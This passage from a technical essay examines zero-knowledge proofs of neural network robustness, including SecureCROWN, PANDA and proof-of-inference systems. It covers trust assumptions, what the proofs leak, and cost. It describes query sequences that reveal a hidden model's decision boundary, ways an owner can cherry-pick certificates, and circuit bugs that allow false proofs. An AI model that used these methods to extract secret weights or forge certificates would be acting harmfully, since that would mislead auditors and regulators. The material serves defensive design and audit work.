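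At the end, the owner sends its share of the final bound to the customer, who adds the two shares. The sum is a lower bound, over the whole ball, on the correct class's score minus the other class's score. If it is positive, the network cannot assign the other class to any input in the ball. A ten-class problem needs nine such comparisons to rule out every other class, although these could share the bounds on the hidden layers.

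Song and colleagues tested eight ReLU networks, from two layers of 20 neurons to ten layers of 200. SecureCROWN reached the same decision as ordinary CROWN in every test, including many close to the limit of what CROWN can certify. Runs took 0.1 to 200.5 seconds, depending on the neural network and the connection. For the largest network, the parties exchanged 604 MB, and the dealer first had to prepare 31 GB of random data, which can be used for only one query.

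### What SecureCROWN's customers have to trust

These results assume that both parties are "honest but curious", meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues object that an audit is needed only when the parties don't trust each other. A dishonest owner could enter a more robust network than the one it deploys without the customer noticing. The parties must also trust the dealer not to collude with either of them, although they could replace the dealer with a longer preparation protocol.

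Protecting against parties who break the rules is possible but adds a lot of communication. When Song and colleagues ran the same algorithm in a general-purpose system on a network with five layers of 256 neurons, this protection increased the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN's specialised version, without the protection, took 4.3 seconds and exchanged 113 MB, so a specialised version with the protection might also be practical. It would still have to check the owner's weights against a public commitment, because the owner could follow every rule and still enter the wrong network.

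SecureCROWN also produces no proof that the customer can pass on. Zhong and colleagues point out that its results are not publicly verifiable, so a regulator who did not take part in the calculation would have to take the customer's word for the result.

Hiding the query does little for a patient who then sends the same record unencrypted to the model's owner to get a prediction, so SecureCROWN should be combined with methods that keep the prediction private too. An auditor benefits more directly because the owner never sees the test inputs. Unlike in an ordinary audit, the auditor could reuse them for the next version of the model.

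### What the architecture gives away

PANDA, SecureCROWN and the audit system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reveal the network's architecture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that many systems for proving inference do the same, although the architecture may be valuable. Shen and colleagues accept a similar leak for hardware. Their proofs reveal roughly how many gates a circuit has, which a seller may be happy to advertise.

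The simplest way to hide the number of layers is to pad the network, as Zhong and colleagues suggest. In a ReLU network, the owner can insert a dummy layer that passes every value on unchanged, because hidden values are never negative and a second ReLU does not affect them. But the proof takes as long as if the layer were real. Disguising two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons as three would increase PANDA's proving time from about 102 to 226 seconds.

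Careless padding can also loosen the bounds. Suppose the owner adds a dummy layer to the two-neuron network. With the lower lines that CROWN's usual rule selects, the tool can only bound each hidden value between −2 and 2. It therefore treats the dummy neurons as unstable, and the bound rises from y ≤ 3 to y ≤ 3.5. The owner can avoid this by adding 10 to each value before the dummy ReLU and subtracting 10 afterwards, which keeps the dummy neurons always on and returns the bound to 3.

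A more thorough solution is a proof system that hides the architecture. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) describe a network as a graph of matrix operations and prove each operation without revealing the graph. A second proof shows that those proofs are valid and compresses them. For M operations on n × n matrices, proving time grows as Mn², while proof size and verification time grow only as the logarithm of Mn. Their framework is for verifiable deep learning in general, and nobody seems to have applied it to region proofs. PANDA looks like a natural candidate because it consists largely of matrix operations. According to the survey, hiding the architecture generally makes proofs more complex and rules out shortcuts designed for a particular architecture.

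### What the claims give away

Even when a proof leaks nothing, the statement it proves can reveal information about the model. If the owner proves a single class for each cell of a grid, and the proved cells fill 99% of the input space, anyone can turn the list of cells and classes into a lookup table that matches the model on that 99%, without seeing the weights or querying the model. Covering more of the input space therefore partly conflicts with keeping the model secret.

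How much a proof reveals depends on the property. A proof that a controller's output never exceeds a safety limit reveals much less than a proof of its decision in every cell. The owner should still fix the limit before running the tool, for example by taking it from a published standard. Otherwise, a claim such as y ≤ 3.0001 suggests that the tool's bound was just below that number.

### What repeated answers give away

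A customer can learn more by asking several questions about the same input. Suppose the owner will try to prove local robustness at x₀ for any radius up to 0.1. The customer first asks for 0.05. If the owner supplies a proof, the customer asks for 0.075, and otherwise for 0.025. A proof for one radius covers every smaller one, so each answer halves the range in which the largest certifiable radius can lie. After ten answers, the remaining range is

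0.1 / 2¹⁰ = 0.1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0001.

Refusing to answer does not prevent this. If the owner supplies every proof it can, the customer can infer from a refusal that the owner could not find one, and so learns as much as from a "no". This does not break the zero-knowledge guarantee, which covers what each proof reveals, not what people can infer from which claims come with proofs.

Several radii together can reveal part of the decision boundary. If the nearest part of the boundary is flat and satisfies aᵀx = b, the largest robust radius at x, with the change in each feature limited separately, is

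|aᵀx − b| / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

For a network with six inputs, the radii at seven suitably chosen points facing the same flat piece of the decision boundary are enough to locate that piece. Finding those radii takes about 70 yes-or-no answers. FairProof returns a radius with each certificate, so seven certificates could be enough. CROWN's certifiable radius is usually smaller than the true one, so it locates the boundary less accurately, but this radius still depends on the secret weights.

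The same method can also reveal a hidden region. Starting from a known point inside a hidden box, a customer can change one feature at a time and ask whether the new point is still covered. Ten answers locate one side of the box to within 1/1,024 of the starting range. A box with six inputs has 12 sides, so 120 answers locate them all.

SecureCROWN reveals more per answer because the customer receives a number. In the two-neuron network at x₀ = (0.8, 0.7), both neurons stay active for small ε, and the lower bound on y is 1.6 − 2ε, apart from tiny numerical errors. A customer who asks about radii of 0.01 and 0.05 gets 1.58 and 1.50. Dividing the 0.08 difference between the bounds by the 0.04 difference between the radii gives 2, which is how strongly the output responds to its inputs near x₀. Returning only "robust" or "unknown" would reduce this leak, but the parties would need one more secure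 comparison.

An owner can limit all these leaks by offering only a few fixed radii. With three radii, each input has four possible outcomes, so the customer learns at most two bits from each input. The owner can also cap the number of requests and refuse suspicious sequences of nearby inputs. With SecureCROWN only the cap is possible, because the owner cannot see what the customer is asking. A cap on each customer fails if several customers pool their answers.

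## What is lost compared with open verification

Limiting the questions customers may ask protects the weights but also limits what outsiders can learn about the network. Someone who has the weights can run any tool on them and use each result to decide what to check next, while a verifier who has only a commitment learns only what the owner chooses to prove.

### Failures that nobody outside can find

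If a tool cannot settle a claim about an open network, anyone can try a stronger tool. With public weights, anyone could run α,β-CROWN on the 97 robot-detection claims that CROWN left undecided in the PANDA tests. It might prove some of them and find counterexamples to others, meaning inputs that the network gets wrong. At the 2026 verification competition, more than a third of the problems α,β-CROWN solved ended in a counterexample.

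When the weights are hidden and the owner provides no proof, the verifier cannot tell whether the claim is false or the method failed to prove a true claim. Zhong and colleagues note that CROWN cannot reliably show that a claim is false, and that PANDA therefore has the same limit. In the two-neuron network, y ≤ 2.5 is true, but y ≤ 1.5 is false because y can reach 2. CROWN's upper bound on y is 3, so the owner can prove neither claim, and the verifier cannot tell which one is true.

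The verifier can still search for errors by querying the model, but this is a weak substitute, since even attacks that used the weights missed most of the errors that Zhou and colleagues planted.

A better remedy is to make the owner search for counterexamples, which are easy to prove in zero knowledge. To refute y ≤ 1.5, the owner publishes the input (1, 1) with a proof of inference that the output is 2. The two sides can agree that the owner must give a region proof or a proved counterexample for every claim, and that a claim with neither counts as failed. An exact tool can settle any such claim about a ReLU network given enough time. However, the region proof would then have to cover the tool's case splits, which no published zero-knowledge system for neural networks appears to do. Until one does, some true claims by honest owners will count as failed under this rule.

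Some faults are not covered by any claim on the list. Suppose a loan model approves every application that asks for exactly 7,777 dollars and names 13 dependants. Robustness proofs for ordinary applicants would still succeed, because this combination lies outside every certified ball. An analyst who can read the weights might notice a neuron that responds only to that combination, and would then know what to test. Zhong and colleagues warn that secrecy can block other kinds of inspection, which a robustness certificate does not replace.

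A commitment to the weights lets the owner answer new questions later, but someone has to think of those questions. The owner could show the weights to a few inspectors, ask them to propose questions, and publicly prove the answers. Customers would have to trust the inspectors to choose good questions, but wouldn't have to rely on them to report the answers honestly, because the proofs would be public.

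### Certificates that the owner selects

An owner who chooses which claims to prove can make a poor network look good. If a network is certifiable at only 1% of inputs, an owner with 10,000 candidate inputs can expect to find about 100 certifiable ones and publish a valid certificate for each. The owner can also choose a tiny radius, or compare the predicted class only with classes that the network never confuses it with.

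The verifier can prevent this by fixing the list of claims beforehand, including the regions, the properties, the numerical precision and a deadline. Claims without a proof then still count toward the total, so the medical network in the PANDA tests would score 54 out of 100 instead of showing 54 successes with no total. At the speed of PANDA's largest ReLU network, a list of 100 claims takes about six hours on one processor core.

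If the list is a sample from a wider population, the inputs must also be fresh, as in a random audit.

Certificates also do not carry over to a retrained model, because retraining changes the weights and therefore the commitment. A public, dated log of commitments would stop an owner from presenting last year's certificates alongside this year's model.

### More things to trust

Users of an open tool have to trust the tool and the computer it runs on. A zero-knowledge proof also requires trust in the cryptography, the circuit (the list of equations and lookups that the proof checks), and sometimes a setup procedure.

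The cryptography depends on certain problems being too hard to solve. PANDA and zkGPT, a system for proving language model outputs, both use a commitment scheme called Hyrax on the same elliptic curve. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts the curve's security at around 100 bits, so an attack would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Someone with a large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve schemes and forge proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes schemes built from hash functions as a plausible alternative.

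Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret random number. They must then destroy the number, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Groth16, an older system, needs a new setup for every circuit, while a single PLONK setup works for many (Wang, 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*). Several parties can contribute to a PLONK setup in turn, and it is secure if at least one of them destroys their share of the secret. Owners can avoid the problem by choosing a scheme without a trusted setup, such as Hyrax.

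Errors in the circuit are harder to avoid. Developers have to write both the computation that produces the witness and the constraints that the verifier checks, and the two may not match. In the IBP construction, for example, omitting the constraint that forbids negative entries in the split weights would let an owner prove a false bound. Ordinary tests would not reveal the mistake because an honest prover always splits the weights correctly, so testers have to try to prove false bounds.

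Such mismatches occur in widely used software. *Language-Agnostic Detection of Computation-Constraint Inconsistencies in ZKP Programs via Value Inference* (Kolozyan, Vandenbogaerde and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in six popular zero-knowledge projects, 13 of which maintainers have since fixed. Earlier models of such bugs could not describe 12 of the 15, so older checking tools would probably have missed those 12. The study does not give an error rate for proofs about neural networks.

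LogUp, a common lookup argument, can miss errors at scale because it counts how often each value occurs in a finite field. Modulo 101, for example, a value that occurs 101 times has a count of zero, so the check would miss an invalid value repeated that often. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion for a computation that needs about 700 billion lookups, so it splits the lookups into batches too small for any count to wrap around to zero. PANDA also uses LogUp, but its field is so large that this cannot happen.

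Developers have a strong incentive to remove constraints, because each one adds to the proving time. Many are redundant, since software for proving machine-learning models builds circuits from ready-made parts and each part includes every check it might need. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, show why removing them is risky. Suppose a circuit contains three constraints:

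x + y = 10,  0 ≤ x ≤ 10,  0 ≤ y ≤ 10.

The equation and the range of one variable together imply the range of the other, so either the check on x or the check on y is redundant. But if a developer removes both, x = 50 and y = −40 becomes a valid witness.

Xue and colleagues built a tool that uses abstract interpretation, applied here to the circuit instead of the network, to work out facts about every variable. It records which constraints each fact came from. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, and it rejects circular reasoning like that in the example. On circuits from two widely used frameworks, the tool removed 25.5% of constraints on average and 48.7% at most, and it reduced proving time by 33.4% on average. Earlier optimisers removed at most 0.4% of constraints from the same circuits.

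These circuits were for inference. The guarantee is only that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original, so any error in the original remains.

Unlike the weights, the circuit is public, so anyone can audit it. Developers can also check the mathematics by computer. Solberg reports that Anthropic did this in Lean for FlashProve, its system for proving language model outputs. The company proved the protocol's soundness, completeness and zero-knowledge property, but only tested the programs that implement the protocol. A region proof would need one more theorem, stating that the circuit's constraints imply the region statement.

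### Tying the certificate to the model that answers

The owner could prove a property over a region for one network and then answer customers with another, so each answer also needs a proof of inference against the same commitment. If the input lies in the region and both proofs are valid, the answer has the proved property.

Both proofs must be about the same whole-number network. PANDA and zkGPT use the same commitment scheme, but PANDA's main tests used 14 bits of precision and zkGPT uses 16. To combine them, an owner would have to use one version of the weights for both proofs or prove how the two versions relate.

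The provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query a service anonymously and demand proofs, with penalties if the provider cannot supply them. A provider that uses the wrong model for one request in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random checks. This works only if the provider must commit to its answer before learning that the query came from a regulator.

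For any network that region proofs can currently handle, linking the certificate to deployment should be affordable. zkGPT proves a run of GPT-2, a language model about 40 times the size of PANDA's largest network, in 21.8 seconds. The proof is 101 KB and takes 0.35 seconds to verify. Proofs of inference now reach much larger models:

| System | What it proved | Proving speed | Hides the weights |
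|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 21.8 s for one pass | Yes |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek, 2025 | Parts of DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 57 hours for one matrix product | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | about 111 tokens a second | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | No |

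The speeds are not directly comparable, because the systems run on different hardware and prove different things. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove a whole reply at once and report 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2. Short texts are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a separate test of the same software, where 16 tokens of GPT-2 took 104 seconds. Going from 4 tokens to 32 increased the time only 1.8-fold, so most of the time at these lengths is fixed overhead.

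ZK-DeepSeek, Wang's version of DeepSeek-V3, supports the full model only in design. Wang timed individual components on a 24-token input. Proving the multiplication by one matrix of 3.7 million weights took 204,138 seconds. Proofs about the weights took about 95% of that time, and the owner can reuse them. At that rate, the same workstation would need about 1,100 years to produce the reusable proofs for all 671 billion weights. Wang expects graphics processors to speed this up by several orders of magnitude.

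FlashProve shows how quickly the field has moved, though Llama 4 Maverick is easier to prove because it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and by default each proof checks a single token. Sable checks the entire reply, including the sampling, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But its proofs reveal some values from the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights.

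Checks that need less computation also tend to reveal more about the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a 388-second proof for a 7-billion-parameter model with a spot check that takes milliseconds. The spot check shows the client the weights along a path through the network.

Providers also have to serve the version of the model that they prove. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard test. Song (2026) therefore proposes, in *FlashProve-Next*, checking the floating-point model that providers actually run by sampling parts of the computation and allowing for rounding. The design also commits the provider to its hidden prompts, which affect a language model's behaviour as much as its weights do. But the default settings would accept a reply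 even if just under half of the computation were wrong. These settings are strict enough to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but too loose to carry a region certificate over to an individual answer.

### Whether cryptography or verification limits scale

On PANDA's largest ReLU network, CROWN takes 0.44 seconds and the proof takes 226 seconds. But cryptography may not be what limits the size of the network, since proofs of inference use much the same techniques and cover models thousands of times larger.

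A rough calculation suggests that faster proof software would remove much of this gap. By the earlier count, CROWN on a ten-layer network of 1,000 neurons per layer needs about 200 million rescalings and sign checks. Sable handled about 700 billion lookups in 398 seconds on one graphics processor, or 1.8 billion a second. At that rate, even with ten lookups per number, the lookups for the CROWN proof would take only about a second. CROWN may need more digits than Sable's small field can hold, and hiding the weights would add work, so the real figure would be higher, but probably still far below PANDA's.

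Cryptography cannot tighten the bounds. Even with full access to the weights, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems on two tiny vision transformers unsolved. If a tool cannot prove a property with open weights, the model's owner has no proof to convert into a zero-knowledge one.

Between these extremes, both limits apply. Branch and bound could settle more claims, but at PANDA's current speed, proving a claim with 10,000 branches would take about 26 days on one core. Cryptography therefore limits how much splitting an owner can practically do, but the verification method more tightly limits how large a network can be for anyone to prove something useful about it.

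### What a formal statement can capture

For language models, nobody has agreed on the region or the property to verify, so the problem arises before either limit applies. Even the hospital's requirement that a typo should not change the predicted risk does not translate directly into a ball. A network converts text into a list of numbers, and a ball around that list contains points that no sentence produces and may exclude harmless rewordings. Checking the rewordings one by one isn't feasible, because a 100-word text with five acceptable substitutes for each word has 6¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁷⁸.

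The output is as hard to specify as the input, because "the reply does no harm" is not a list of inequalities on the network's outputs. An owner could train a second network to score harm and prove that the score stays below a limit, but the proof would be only as reliable as the second network's scores.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should aim for guarantees despite such problems, because testing cannot rule out rare failures. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verification tool produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A region statement is a very small case of this, with a set of inputs in place of the world model.

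Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A proof is only as good as the model of the world it uses, and Dickson doubts that anyone can build a detailed enough model for the most serious threats. Ruling out harm from an engineered virus, for instance, would require a far better model of human biology than exists today.

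Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered several critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, as it is elsewhere in safety engineering, and that an incomplete model can be useful if its assumptions about what it leaves out are conservative.

Suppose an aircraft collision-avoidance network takes the distance to another aircraft as an input, and a proof shows that it always advises a turn when that input is below 1,000 metres. If the radar can be wrong by 50 metres, an aircraft at 990 metres may appear at 1,040, and the proof does not cover that reading. Engineers can fix this by proving the property for all readings below 1,050 metres. The guarantee then depends on the radar error never exceeding 50 metres, which they can test but not prove. This supports Dickson's point that some assumption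 about the world always remains, and Ammann's that engineers can state the assumption openly and leave a margin for it.

The argument for guarantees is therefore strongest for small systems with measurable inputs. An owner may be able to get guarantees for a larger system by letting an unverified model propose actions and having a small, verified controller decide which to allow. That controller could be small enough for a system like PANDA to handle.

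Dickson's objection is still the stronger one for general-purpose language models, because neither side has offered a specification of harmless behaviour that a tool could check. Zhong and colleagues themselves cautioned in 2026 that a local robustness certificate does not establish overall safety, and that readers may think it proves more than it does.
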